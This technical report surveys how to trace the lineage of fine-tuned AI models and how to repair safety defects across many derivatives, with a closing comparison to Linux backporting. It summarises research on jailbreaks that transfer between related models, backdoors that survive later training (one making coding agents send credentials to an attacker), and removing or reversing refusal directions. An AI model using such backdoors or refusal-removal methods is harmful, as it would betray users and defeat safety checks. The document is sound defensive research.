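A file of weights has no comparable history. It contains no list of training steps and no fixing commit to look for, and it need not identify its parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* argues for inferring descent from the weights themselves, since most public models lack documentation.

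### Estimating descent from the weights

A derivative's base model can be inferred from its weights because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples weights at the same positions in each model and compares them with those of 37 known bases. On a scale where 1 means the weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

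The tool's developers tested it on 15 public models whose publishers had documented their parents, checking each model against eight candidate bases. The tool identified all 13 correct pairings and raised no false alarms in the 107 wrong ones. The test was small and not independent, but the gap between related and unrelated models was wide.

The same samples can reveal what went into a merged model. Suppose that M is a mixture of the base B and two derivatives, D₁ and D₂. Subtracting the base gives

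M − B = a₁(D₁ − B) + a₂(D₂ − B)

where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of the two derivatives. The subtraction is essential, because D₁ and D₂ are so close to B that their raw weights look almost the same. What each holder's tuning changed is much more distinctive, and an ordinary least-squares fit can separate the parts. For one merge with a published recipe, the tool recovered the shares to within 0.011.

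Weight fingerprinting can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because no weights pass between them. Someone who deliberately disguises the weights may also escape detection. Ordinary changes to a model can cause problems too. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several fingerprinting methods after fine-tuning, pruning, compression and merging, and found that some varied considerably from one derived model to another.

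For safety fixes, telling versions of one base apart is the more serious problem. In an example from Bin Adil and Aamir, a fine-tuned model matches two releases of Mistral-7B equally well, and their tool declares a tie. A defective base and its corrected version could be at least as close to each other as those two releases. The weights would then identify the family but not whether the holder started before or after the fix, so the holder has to record the version when it starts tuning.

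Such evidence may also fail to settle a dispute. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu model and Alibaba's Qwen, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. A consortium could avoid some of these problems by asking each holder to file a fingerprint in advance. A fingerprint takes up only about 1.5 megabytes, but it can reveal which other models the holder mixed in.

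### What fine-tuning does to a defect

Any derivative of a defective base may have the defect, but fine-tuning can also remove it or create one that the base never had. Testing both the derivative and the exact base it came from usually distinguishes these cases. If both fail, the derivative probably inherited the defect. If only the base fails, fine-tuning removed or hid it. If only the derivative fails, the holder's changes are the likely cause.

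Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals, seem to pass readily from a base model to its descendants. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 base models of a billion weights each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They made two safety-trained models from each base, changing only the order of the training examples. They then collected 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 models.

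Two copies of the same base model were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for separate pretraining runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. Sharing a pretraining run therefore mattered far more than sharing data. National derivatives of a joint model would all share one run, so an attack that works on one country's derivative would be worth testing on all the others.

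However, the 0.984 is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, because continued pretraining in Hindi or Arabic changes a model much more than reordering its safety examples does. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) did test models fine-tuned for different purposes. It found that prompts that broke a base model transferred better to models fine-tuned from it than prompts from unrelated base models did.

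Even near-identical copies of a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Of the prompts that broke one copy at least nine times in ten, only 75% broke the other that often. A refusal of one known jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a holder's model is unaffected.

Experiments on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, disagree more. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was meant to make each model issue a command that sent private credentials to an attacker. At first, each model did so in all 100 test cases. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks, they did so in 8, 20 and 7 cases respectively. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded the models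 for solving tasks, the counts were 7, 20 and 8.

In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a backdoor survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on one benchmark and every time on another. The two studies used different tasks, triggers and training data, so their results can't be compared directly. But they show that a holder can't assume a backdoor is gone because the model has had a lot of later training.

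Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to displace an unknown backdoor by training a second, known one into the same model. Across 115 experiments, this erased the original about 56% of the time. In the rest, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger set off the new behaviour. Testing only for the old behaviour would miss the second of these outcomes. Because this training was a deliberate defence, the 56% figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary national tuning would erase a backdoor.

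Fine-tuning can itself create a defect. Researchers had already shown in 2023 that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, and the Arabic experiment with Qwen3-4B is a recent example. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful data did.

Since 2023, researchers have mostly studied why this happens. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed causes. Safety training may act mainly on the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. The similarity between the new data and the earlier safety data may also matter.

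There is also evidence that the models still detect harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. In every one, a simple readout of the model's internal activity could still identify harmful requests, although some of the models had become less likely to refuse them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) suggests a compatible explanation, that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns this internal signal into a refusal. If so, a repair may only need to restore that mechanism. But a holder has to test its model's answers to know whether it is safe, because the signal can persist in a model that refuses less often.

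### How many tests are enough

A weakened defect is easy to miss. If it appears in a share p of tests, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. After fine-tuning, the rate in Zhan and colleagues' largest model was still 7%, so a tester would need 42 tests to bring that chance below 5%. When the trigger came as early as possible, the rate in the 7-billion-weight model was 2%, which would require 149 tests. Both counts are for a tester who already knows the trigger.

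Scoring the answers is another source of error. Chang and colleagues used a program to score their jailbreaks and estimated an average success rate of 52.8%. They lowered the estimate to 27.8% after a human audit showed that the program had missed many refusals. The program would probably make more mistakes in languages for which it had less training data, so people who speak the derivative's language should check a sample of the answers before anyone publishes a status.

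### When the holder keeps the weights private

A holder that won't share its weights can run the test itself. The core team would send the prompts, the scoring rules and, if the holder no longer has a copy, the defective base model to use as a control. If the holder's set-up doesn't reproduce the failure in the base model, a clean result for the derivative means little. The control catches honest mistakes, such as wrong settings, but it doesn't stop a holder from reporting a false result. Guarding against that requires someone independent to query the derivative.

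Testing a derivative for the defect requires only query access. Fifty prompts with 20 answers each make 1,000 queries per derivative, a modest number for an institution that runs a national service. But the service may include a filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. The service could then pass the test while the weights still have the defect, and anyone who received those weights without the filter would be exposed. The published status should specify whether it applies to the service or to the model.

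Queries may also help identify an undeclared derivative. Chang and colleagues matched models by which jailbreaks worked on them and found the right pretraining run among 75 every time. A random set of 50 prompts was enough 98% of the time. They showed this only for copies with the same safety-training recipe, so the method may not work after a country's own fine-tuning.

Some services also report how probable the model considers each word of a text that the user supplies. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, used this to infer the direction of descent, which matters because a parent's defect can pass to its child but not the other way. Fine-tuning makes a model's training texts more probable, and its descendants tend to inherit the increase. For a task τ, a possible parent f and a model m, the researchers calculated

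δ(τ) = average of [log-probability under m − log-probability under f]

over a set of texts from that task. If f is the parent, δ should be large for the one task that m learned last and close to zero for the others. If f is a grandparent, at least two tasks should show an increase. If f is actually a descendant of m, at least one value should be negative. The method scores every pair on this pattern and then finds the family tree with the highest total.

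On 25 small family trees, the method found the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers used the original training examples, and 56% of the time when they used other examples of the same kind. Guessing would have been right at most one time in six. When the weights were available, a simple comparison of distances between models recovered every link, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

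Working with these trees was also easier than a real search would be. The researchers knew the original base and all the possible training tasks, no model was missing from the set, and none was a merger of several parents. A core team looking for an undeclared national derivative could rely on few of these conditions. If a holder supplies neither test results nor query access, the core team can justify only the status "under investigation", and should publish that.

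## Adding one weight patch to many fine-tuned models

Once the core team knows which derivatives have the defect, the option that would take the least work is a single weight patch, a set of weight changes that the team computes once and every holder adds to its own model. Researchers have tried this on fine-tuned models with up to 27 billion weights, so applying their results to national derivatives is an inference. One patch often makes many of the models safer, but applying it at a strength that repairs one model can leave another unsafe or make it refuse harmless requests.

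### The arithmetic

Write Δ for the holder's changes to the base (t in the earlier notation) and p for the patch. Then

repaired derivative = base + Δ + λp

where λ is the strength, a number by which the holder multiplies the whole patch before adding it.

The most obvious patch is the corrected base model's weights minus the defective base model's weights. Adding it to the defective base at strength 1 gives exactly the corrected base. The patch is not guaranteed to work on a derivative, because fine-tuning has changed the weights it was computed for.

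How much this matters depends on how far the tuning moved the weights. Let g measure how strongly a model leans towards refusing a particular request. For a small patch,

g(base + Δ + λp) ≈ g(base + Δ) + λ p·∇g(base + Δ)

The gradient ∇g lists how much g would change for a small change in each weight, and p·∇g adds up those effects over the whole patch. Light tuning should leave the gradient close to the base model's, so the patch would affect the derivative model much as it affects the base. Heavy continued pretraining may change the gradient so much that the same patch has little effect or does harm.

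### A toy case

Take a model with only two weights, which reads two numbers from each request. The first number is 1 if the request is dangerous and 0 if it isn't. The second is always 1. A harmful request is therefore (1, 1) and a harmless one is (0, 1). The model refuses when

(w + Δ + λp)·input > 0

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose the base model has weights w = (0.2, −0.5). It scores the harmful request at 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and complies, which is the defect. Adding the patch p = (0.3, 0.4), scaled by λ, adds 0.7λ to the harmful request's score but also 0.4λ to the harmless request's score.

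| Model | Δ | Harmful request | Harmless request | Strengths that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0) | −0.3 + 0.7λ | −0.5 + 0.4λ | 0.43 to 1.25 |
| Derivative A | (−0.05, 0.05) | −0.3 + 0.7λ | −0.45 + 0.4λ | 0.43 to 1.125 |
| Derivative B | (−0.3, −0.4) | −1.0 + 0.7λ | −0.9 + 0.4λ | 1.43 to 2.25 |
| Derivative C | (−0.4, 0.3) | −0.4 + 0.7λ | −0.2 + 0.4λ | none |

No single patch strength λ works for both derivative A and derivative B. A refuses the harmless request once λ exceeds 1.125, but B doesn't refuse the harmful one until λ exceeds about 1.43. B's fine-tuning happens to have changed the weights by exactly −p, which cancels the patch at λ = 1, so B needs a λ that is 1 higher than the base model needs. No λ works for derivative C, because it starts refusing the harmless request at 0.5 and the harmful one only at 0.57.

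If every holder chose its own strength, A could use 0.8 and B could use 1.8, but C would still be broken. A better patch is p = (1.5, 0), which does not change the harmless request's score. With it, all three derivatives behave correctly at strength 1.

Even the better patch has a drawback, because it can make derivative A refuse questions it used to answer. Suppose a nurse asks about a lethal dose, and the model represents the question as (0.5, 1), halfway to dangerous. The patch raises A's score for this question from −0.375 to 0.375, so A refuses.

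### Computing the patch

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, computed a patch by subtracting an unsafe model's weights from a safe model's, a method they named RESTA. The safe model was the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and the unsafe one was a copy they trained to answer 100 harmful questions helpfully. Subtracting the model from before chat training instead would have mixed safety with helpfulness in the patch, because chat training had taught both.

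RESTA assumes that fine-tuning changed the model as it changed derivative B, shifting the weights in the unsafe direction while also making useful changes. Adding the patch should then cancel the unsafe shift. *LSSF* (2026) describes a variant that adds only a low-rank part of the patch, the part that a few main directions capture.

RESTA repairs derivatives of a base that was safe to begin with, but a core team might need to fix a defect in the base itself. The team could make a patch by subtracting the defective base from the corrected one. If the corrected base also contained six months of other improvements, however, the patch would contain them too, a problem that Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided. It would be better to compute the patch from a copy of the old base in which the team had fixed only the defect.

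Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, derive a patch from a model's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer computes while the model reads a prompt. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the safe base, average the activity at the end of the prompts for each group, and subtract one average from the other. After scaling to length 1, the result is a direction v. For a weight matrix W, the patched version is

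W + λ v(vᵀW)

vᵀW gives the matrix's contribution along v, and the patch adds λ times that contribution. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) uses λ = 0.2 for its main results on small models, which increases the base's output along the safety direction by a fifth and leaves the rest unchanged. The change is computed once from the base and added to every derivative. The patch needs no training, and finding the direction takes a minute or two on one older graphics processor. The paper also reports that a direction taken from another model can improve safety, although how well this works varies between models.

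*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the patch against simulated fine-tuning. The patch is an adapter that starts at zero, and training alternates between two phases.

In phase A the patch is off. The program trains all the weights of a copy of the base on one batch of harmful examples and one batch of ordinary tasks, which imitates what a careless or malicious customer might do. In phase B the program freezes those weights and switches the patch on. It then adjusts only the patch, so that the patched model refuses harmful requests and still does ordinary tasks. With θ for the weights of the copy, φ for the patch and L for the training error, one round is

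Phase A: θ ← θ − η₁∇L(θ; harmful answers and ordinary tasks)

Phase B: φ ← φ − η₂∇L(θ + φ; refusals and ordinary tasks)

where η₁ and η₂ set the size of each step. The next phase A continues from the damaged copy, so the damage grows and the patch has to work at every stage of it. The whole process took about 21 minutes for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and adding the finished patch to a derivative took 0.41 seconds.

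### Testing one patch on many derivatives

Li and colleagues tested the patch on Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen3.5 (9 billion). They damaged each model with one of three harmful datasets, of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and counted its safe answers to a separate set of harmful questions. They also tried RESTA and the method of *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which repairs each derivative separately by briefly training it on one example of a refusal.

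| Share of safe answers | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 500 | Llama, 1,000 | Qwen, 100 | Qwen, 500 | Qwen, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18% | 10% | 11% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| RESTA | 99% | 15% | 8% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| One-shot repair | 100% | 67% | 13% | 36% | 53% | 2% |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RESTA repaired the Llama model almost completely after fine-tuning on the smallest dataset and did nothing useful after fine-tuning on the largest. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so size may not be the only reason. The one-shot method shows a similar pattern on Llama. Its developers tested several refusal examples on models damaged with 100 harmful examples, and the choice of refusal example changed the results by only one or two percentage points.

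TRACE also worked when Li and colleagues mixed harmful examples with ordinary tasks. Between 94% and 100% of answers were safe, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's. Another method, Safe Delta, was just as safe, but it cut one Llama model's score on school mathematics from 40% to 2%.

These tests are hard because somebody set out to break the models. National holders would mostly do damage by accident, as in the Arabic experiment with Qwen3-4B. The original tests of RESTA are closer to that case. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on mathematics. When they trained all the weights, the models gave unsafe answers to 22.2% of 550 harmful questions on average, compared with 2.2% for the original Llama 2. RESTA at strength 0.5 cut this to 4.7%. When they trained adapters instead, RESTA cut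 the share from 33.6% to 13.2%. The models lost little of their ability at the tasks.

The 100 training questions came from the same set of 550, which could make the result look better than it is, but the patch also worked on three other sets of questions. RESTA therefore seems adequate for accidental damage to a small model, but not for deliberate damage.

The toy problem of derivatives A and B also appears in real models. Li and colleagues applied RESTA at one shared strength to a maliciously tuned Llama model and to a harmless one that summarised conversations. As they raised the strength, safe answers from the malicious model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, while the harmless model's summary score fell from 50.4 to 6.3. TRACE raised safe answers to 99.7% without lowering the summary score. When they added TRACE's patch using RESTA's method, they got 97.8% safe answers and a summary score of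 46.3. Most of the improvement over RESTA therefore came from a better patch, like (1.5, 0) in the toy case.

The company in this experiment wants one patch strength for all its many customers, but each of 20 national holders in a consortium could try several strengths and keep the one that suits its model. Each holder has to test its repaired model anyway. The failure of a shared strength is therefore less serious for national derivatives than for a commercial service, though trying several strengths wouldn't help a holder whose model resembles derivative C.

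A patch that the core team trains on the base alone may be too narrow. When Li and colleagues trained a patch only on the undamaged base, the repaired derivative gave safe answers 16% of the time, up from 9.6% without repair. With a patch trained only on the most damaged copy, the figure was 9%, and with the full method it was 100%. The base here was already safe, so training on it may have had little to correct, and a patch for a defective base could do better than 16%. The core team would still be wise to make a few imitation derivatives, including some with continued pretraining in other languages, and train the patch on those as well.

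Harmless examples were just as necessary. When Li and colleagues left them out of either phase, the patched model kept repeating the same words, and its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 68.3% to 24.7%, about what guessing would give. With the full method, the score was 68.0%.

The TRACE results don't show whether a patched model would wrongly refuse the nurse's question. The patch is trained on clearly harmful prompts to produce one fixed refusal sentence, and Li and colleagues left borderline requests to future work. A patched model could score 100% for safety and still wrongly refuse many such requests.

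### Public derivatives of unknown origin

Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, directly measured wrong refusals on models that other people had made. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face, filtered them by their documentation and chose a varied group by hand. The group includes models for coding and security work, and some whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. Because the sample isn't random, its averages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole.

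The audit used 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts. Han and Takahashi grouped the results into four scores, each from 0 to 100, for safety, refusal of cyberattack requests, acceptance of harmless requests and general ability. They compared each derivative with the official chat version of its base.

The eight Llama derivatives, with about a billion weights each, had lost 4.2 points on average. One of the eight was the pretrained model without the chat training. The derivatives' general ability had fallen by 9.5 points and their safety by 4.9, but they accepted slightly more harmless requests than the official version. The four small Qwen derivatives had lost 7.7 points on average, mainly because their acceptance of harmless requests had dropped by 20.1 points, while their safety score hadn't fallen. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model too cautious as well as too compliant, and a patch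 that strengthens refusals is the wrong fix for a model that is too cautious.

The effects of adding one patch per base family, in points, were as follows. A positive number is always an improvement.

| Derivatives | Average lost to tuning | Average regained | Safety | Cyber | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 4.2 | +2.3 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
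| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 7.7 | +2.8 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 6.0 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | 3.6 | −0.4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

Han and Takahashi report that the patch recovered about 55% of the average gap for the small Llama models and 36% for the small Qwen models. The Llama average understates the gain in safety. The small Llama derivatives gained more safety than they had lost, and the average stayed low mostly because the patch did not improve general ability, which was their largest loss and which the patch was never likely to restore.

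The patch worked less well on the larger models, which are more relevant to a frontier-scale base. The average gain fell almost to zero at 8 billion weights and turned slightly negative at 27 billion, while wrong refusals increased. Size may not be the whole cause, because for these models Han and Takahashi doubled the patch's strength to 0.4 and tried only one version of it.

The patch's design made a large difference. A simpler version, with one direction for all layers at full strength, raised the small Qwen derivatives' cyber score by 26.8 points. It also cut their acceptance of harmless requests that look dangerous from 26.3% to 4.6%. Even the official Qwen model accepted only 46% of these requests, but a national model that refused about 95% of them would be of little use to a doctor or a security engineer.

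The averages also conceal that three of the eight small Llama derivatives became worse overall after the patch. One of them, Vikhr-Instruct, lost 1.8 points. Han and Takahashi then computed a new patch for it, using ordinary instructions instead of the harmless prompts from their test collections, and the loss became a gain of 0.5 points. The same change raised a Qwen derivative's overall gain from 0.2 to 2.8 points but reduced its safety improvement from 4.6 to 1.6.

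They found no reliable way to predict such cases from the weights. A derivative whose refusal direction had moved far from the base model's gained 6.5 points, while one whose direction had barely moved gained 0.1.

On the small Llama derivatives, RESTA matched the new method's average gain of 2.3 points. It improved safety by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for the new method, but it also raised acceptance of harmless requests by 1.6 points. SafetyLock, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, cut that acceptance by 13.8 points. RESTA, which is older and simpler than the new method, looks like the better choice here for a holder who worries about over-refusal.

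Differences of a point or two in this study mean little, because the three language models that judged the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them. Using a single judge instead of the majority could turn a gain in safety into a loss. The large effects, such as the collapse in acceptance on Qwen, are more credible.

### Other languages and heavier training

Most of the derivatives so far were only lightly tuned. A national holder is likely to go further and continue pretraining on billions of words, and perhaps replace the tokenizer, which divides text into the units a model reads.

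The language of the test matters even for lightly tuned models. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked two derivatives with adapters harmful questions in Chinese, 55.1% of the answers were unsafe, and RESTA reduced this only to 37.8%. When they asked the same questions in English, about 14% of the answers were unsafe after the repair. They had made the patch from English examples. The original Llama 2 was also less safe in Chinese than in English, with 15.3% unsafe answers, so there was less safety to restore.

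The best evidence on continued pretraining comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*. They trained the plain 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then subtracted the plain Llama 2's weights from those of Meta's chat version and added the difference to their Chinese model. This is close to what a core team would want to do, since the chat version is an upstream improvement and the Chinese model derives from the version without it.

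After ordinary instruction training in Chinese, Huang and colleagues' own model gave unsafe answers to 66% of test prompts about insults and 37.5% of those about crime. Adding the difference lowered these figures to 7.5% and 2.5%. They also gave the chat version the same Chinese training, and it was unsafe in 13% and 14.5% of cases. This suggests that adding the safety changes after a holder's own training works better than relying on what the base had before it.

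Huang and colleagues tried the same addition at two strengths on Chinese-LLaMA, a derivative from another team, and neither gave a model that was both safe and Chinese-speaking. At full strength the model became safe, but it answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese and the rest mostly in English. At half strength it answered 99.9% in Chinese, but the share of unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. After further instruction training in Chinese, half strength achieved both, with 1.5% unsafe answers about insults.

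The chat difference contains everything Meta's chat training taught, probably including a habit of answering in English. A patch that targets one defect should interfere less. But a holder who tested only the safety of the answers would have approved the model that answered in English, so the tests have to cover language as well.

Adjusting the patch's strength doesn't help when a derivative has a new tokenizer. A model's input layer has one row of weights for each unit in its vocabulary, and its output layer usually does too. If the holder has changed the vocabulary, the patch's rows no longer match the derivative's. Huang and colleagues had this problem with Breeze, a Traditional Chinese derivative of Mistral-7B, so they left those two layers out of the patch and added the rest at half strength. The result scored 7.77 out of 10 for following instructions, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's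 own chat version. They didn't report safety results for Breeze, so it remains unknown whether a safety fix would still work without those layers.

Two derivatives may also respond differently to the same later change because their pretraining differed. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained copies of a small model on 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or text about safety, then gave them all identical further training. The copies trained on safety text kept more of their refusals. The experiment tested further training, not an added patch, but it is a reason to expect a patch to have uneven results across countries that chose different pretraining texts.

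A weight patch can't be added to a derivative whose structure differs from the base model's. *Command-V* (2025) describes a method for transferring an adapter between such models, which compares their internal activity on the same prompts and uses the match to convert the adapter. It transferred a refusal adapter between models with 8 billion and 3 billion weights, using less compute than training a new one. A similar method might help with NAVER Cloud's model if that model contains none of Nvidia's weights.

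### Fixes outside the weights

A holder can also change the model's input instead of its weights. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) place 50 artificial tokens in front of every request. Each token is a list of numbers rather than a word, and training adjusts those numbers until the model behaves more like a safer reference model. They first train the tokens to make the model imitate the reference model's answers, then to make it more likely to give those answers than the original model's unsafe ones. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, this prefix adds 0.003% to the model's size and 2.5% to its running cost.

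Their experiments also provide the best evidence here on defects other than weak refusals. On prompts that provoke abusive language, the prefix reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for an adapter about 200 times larger. A second prefix reduced gender bias in answers about professions nearly to the level of a model retrained to reduce it. A third made models refuse harmful requests about as reliably as the reference model did.

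The prefixes were hard to combine. On Llama 2, the toxicity prefix lowered the share of toxic results from 100% to 43%, but when Arif and colleagues averaged it with the bias prefix, the share returned to 100%. The best compromise was to train one prefix on toxicity and then on bias, repeating half of the toxicity examples. That left 58% toxic results and almost no explicit gender bias. A consortium that issued a new fix every few months could face the same interference. It would have to train each fix together with the earlier ones and test the combination. A holder who had skipped an earlier fix would have an untested combination.

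The method needs a reference model that is already safe, which a core team would have once it had corrected the base. But Arif and colleagues trained each prefix on the model it was meant to repair. If a core team couldn't see a holder's weights, it would have to either send the holder the training program or hope that a prefix trained on the base also worked on the derivative.

An external filter is a separate program that reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are language models built for this task. Since a filter doesn't depend on the derivative's weights, the core team could give the same one to every holder, including those whose models have new tokenizers or heavy continued pretraining. A holder could install it within hours while a proper repair was under way.

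A filter's usefulness depends on how accurately it judges, though. Li and colleagues scored answers with both of these models and saw no obvious errors in a sample they checked by hand, but all the questions were plainly harmful. Han and Takahashi's general-purpose judge models often disagreed, which shows how much harder open-ended cases are. A filter also has to work in the national language, and it protects only the service in which the holder installs it. When it blocks a wrong answer, such as one about a country's National Day, it can't supply the right one.

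The three weight patches, RESTA, TRACE and the Safety Direction Adapter, all concern what the model will do. None aims to correct a false fact or remove a private record that the model has memorised, so the success of TRACE is no evidence that a patch could remove knowledge from 20 derivatives at once.

### When the holder has the weights

TRACE assumes a company that runs every model on its own computers. The customer chooses the training data but never receives the weights or the patch, so the company can apply the patch last and be sure it stays. In Tapestry, the holder has the weights, decides whether to apply the patch, and may keep training afterwards.

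Further training can undo much of the repair. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used an adapter to teach a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, then trained the model on 7,473 school mathematics problems. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2%. With a second adapter, designed to last longer, the rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2%. A holder would therefore need to keep the patch as a separate file, reapply it after every round of tuning and repeat the tests. Chat Vector also supports tuning first and patching afterward, since it got better results by adding safety after training.

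Anyone who has the patch can also subtract it. Han and Takahashi warn that their directions are dual-use, because reversing the sign weakens refusals instead of strengthening them. They recommend treating the files as controlled material and releasing them in stages after a review for misuse.

This precaution may achieve little for an openly published base. Anyone with the weights of a safe model can compute its refusal direction, and Han and Takahashi cite earlier work in which removing that direction made attacks on Qwen chat models succeed up to about 80% of the time. A patch for a defect that isn't yet public is more sensitive because it could reveal the defect to attackers, as software fixes do.

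## Patching an old version or moving to the corrected base

A holder can bring the fix to its old derivative or move its national changes onto the corrected base. Linux distributors have faced the same choice for decades. A distribution is an operating system that combines the Linux kernel with thousands of other programs, each with its own upstream developers. Those developers usually fix a flaw in their newest version, while the distribution's users run an older one. The distributor can backport the fix to the old version, leaving the rest of it unchanged, or ship the new version with all its other changes.

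### How Linux distributors decide

Debian tells its developers to change as little as possible when they repair a stable release. Users rely on the release's exact behaviour, and any other change could break somebody's system. Developers should therefore backport the fix. They may move to a new upstream version only in certain cases, such as when the fix would require rewriting large amounts of code.

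LWN, a Linux news site, reported a typical case that Henrique described in a talk. Debian's current release contains version 4 of a program, its previous release contains version 3, and the upstream developers release version 5, which fixes a flaw. Users ask for version 5, not realising that it might break their whole workflow. Debian's developers look for the smallest change that removes the flaw and copy it into versions 4 and 3.

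Red Hat, which sells a distribution with a ten-year life cycle, also backports by default. Red Hat's *Backporting Security Fixes* gives the example of PHP, a programming language for websites. Upstream support for PHP 5.3 ended in August 2014, and two months later a flaw became known that could let remote attackers crash a PHP application. The upstream fix was in version 5.4, but moving to 5.4 could have broken customers' programs, so Red Hat put the fix into 5.3. The company is more willing to ship new versions of web browsers and other programs that little else depends on.

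A backport leaves the version number looking old, so security scanners that check only that number raise false alarms. Red Hat's advisories therefore list the CVE numbers of the flaws it has fixed. A register of derivatives would likewise need to list the fixes each holder had applied, because the base version alone wouldn't show them.

Some fixes never reach the old version. A developer of libexpat, a library for reading XML files, describes one in the blog post *how much security is in long term support*. Version 8 of Red Hat's distribution had the flaw, but Red Hat didn't backport the developer's fix, probably because it was too complex. According to Debian's *Understanding and Dealing With LTS Differences*, such cases become more common in the last two years of a release's life, and sometimes the code has changed so radically that nobody can backport the fix.

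### What each strategy costs

Arch and Fedora, two community distributions, move to a new major kernel version every two or three months, unlike Debian. In their 2024 study of Linux patch porting, Li and colleagues compared this strategy with the alternatives across 21 kernel branches from eight distributions.

Most of the other distributors stay on one major version for years and merge groups of fixes from a branch that the Linux developers maintain for that version. They also pick single fixes from the mainline, where all development takes place. SUSE relies on this the most. Amazon mainly moves from one minor version to the next, and these versions contain only fixes.

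The study measured how long fixes took to arrive and how many new bugs came with them. It counted a mainline change as a bug if a later patch repaired it, whether or not the bug affected security. The inherited share is the percentage of these bugs that also reached the distributor's branch.

| Strategy | Distributions | Delay | New mainline bugs inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent new major versions | Arch, Fedora | Almost all fixes within 100 days | 100% |
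| One major version, mostly following a maintained branch | Amazon, Android | About 20% of fixes take 100 days or more | 5–11% |
| One major version, picking many single fixes | SUSE | About 20% of fixes take over 300 days | 14–18% |

No strategy does best on both measures. Frequent rebasing delivers nearly every fix quickly, but it also brings in every new bug. Backporting on a large scale, as SUSE does, isn't safe either, because fixes can themselves contain bugs. Oracle apparently checks whether a fix has needed a correction of its own before copying it, which is a sensible precaution. When Oracle picked a faulty fix, it repaired 60% to 70% of the resulting bugs within a day, compared with 3% to 6% at SUSE.

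Debian inherited only 3% to 7% of new bugs, partly because it ported fewer fixes. For one kernel version, it ported 17.3 fixes a day, while the branch it followed took 24.8. Debian skips fixes for parts of the kernel that it doesn't switch on, so anyone who switches those parts on later gets outdated code. A holder might similarly be tempted to skip a fix because its service doesn't currently use the affected ability.

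Much of the delay had ordinary causes. Ubuntu once went 144 days without merging any groups of fixes because its developers were busy with other work, and Oracle had a gap of 233 days. Fixes also moved faster when their authors labelled them with the change that introduced the bug or marked them for the maintained branches. Such labels appeared on 73% to 81% of the fixes that maintainers ported in their original order, compared with 26% to 40% of those they skipped and picked up later. A core team could similarly help its holders by stating which base version introduced a defect.

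### AI tools for backporting code

Backporting is the only kind of kernel repair that developers can already automate reliably, according to the survey *SoK* (2026). The original patch contains the correct fix, so a tool only has to adapt it to the older version. Writing a new fix is much harder. On 80 difficult kernel crashes, language models edited at least one of the right files in 55% to 66% of cases but repaired at most 6% of the crashes.

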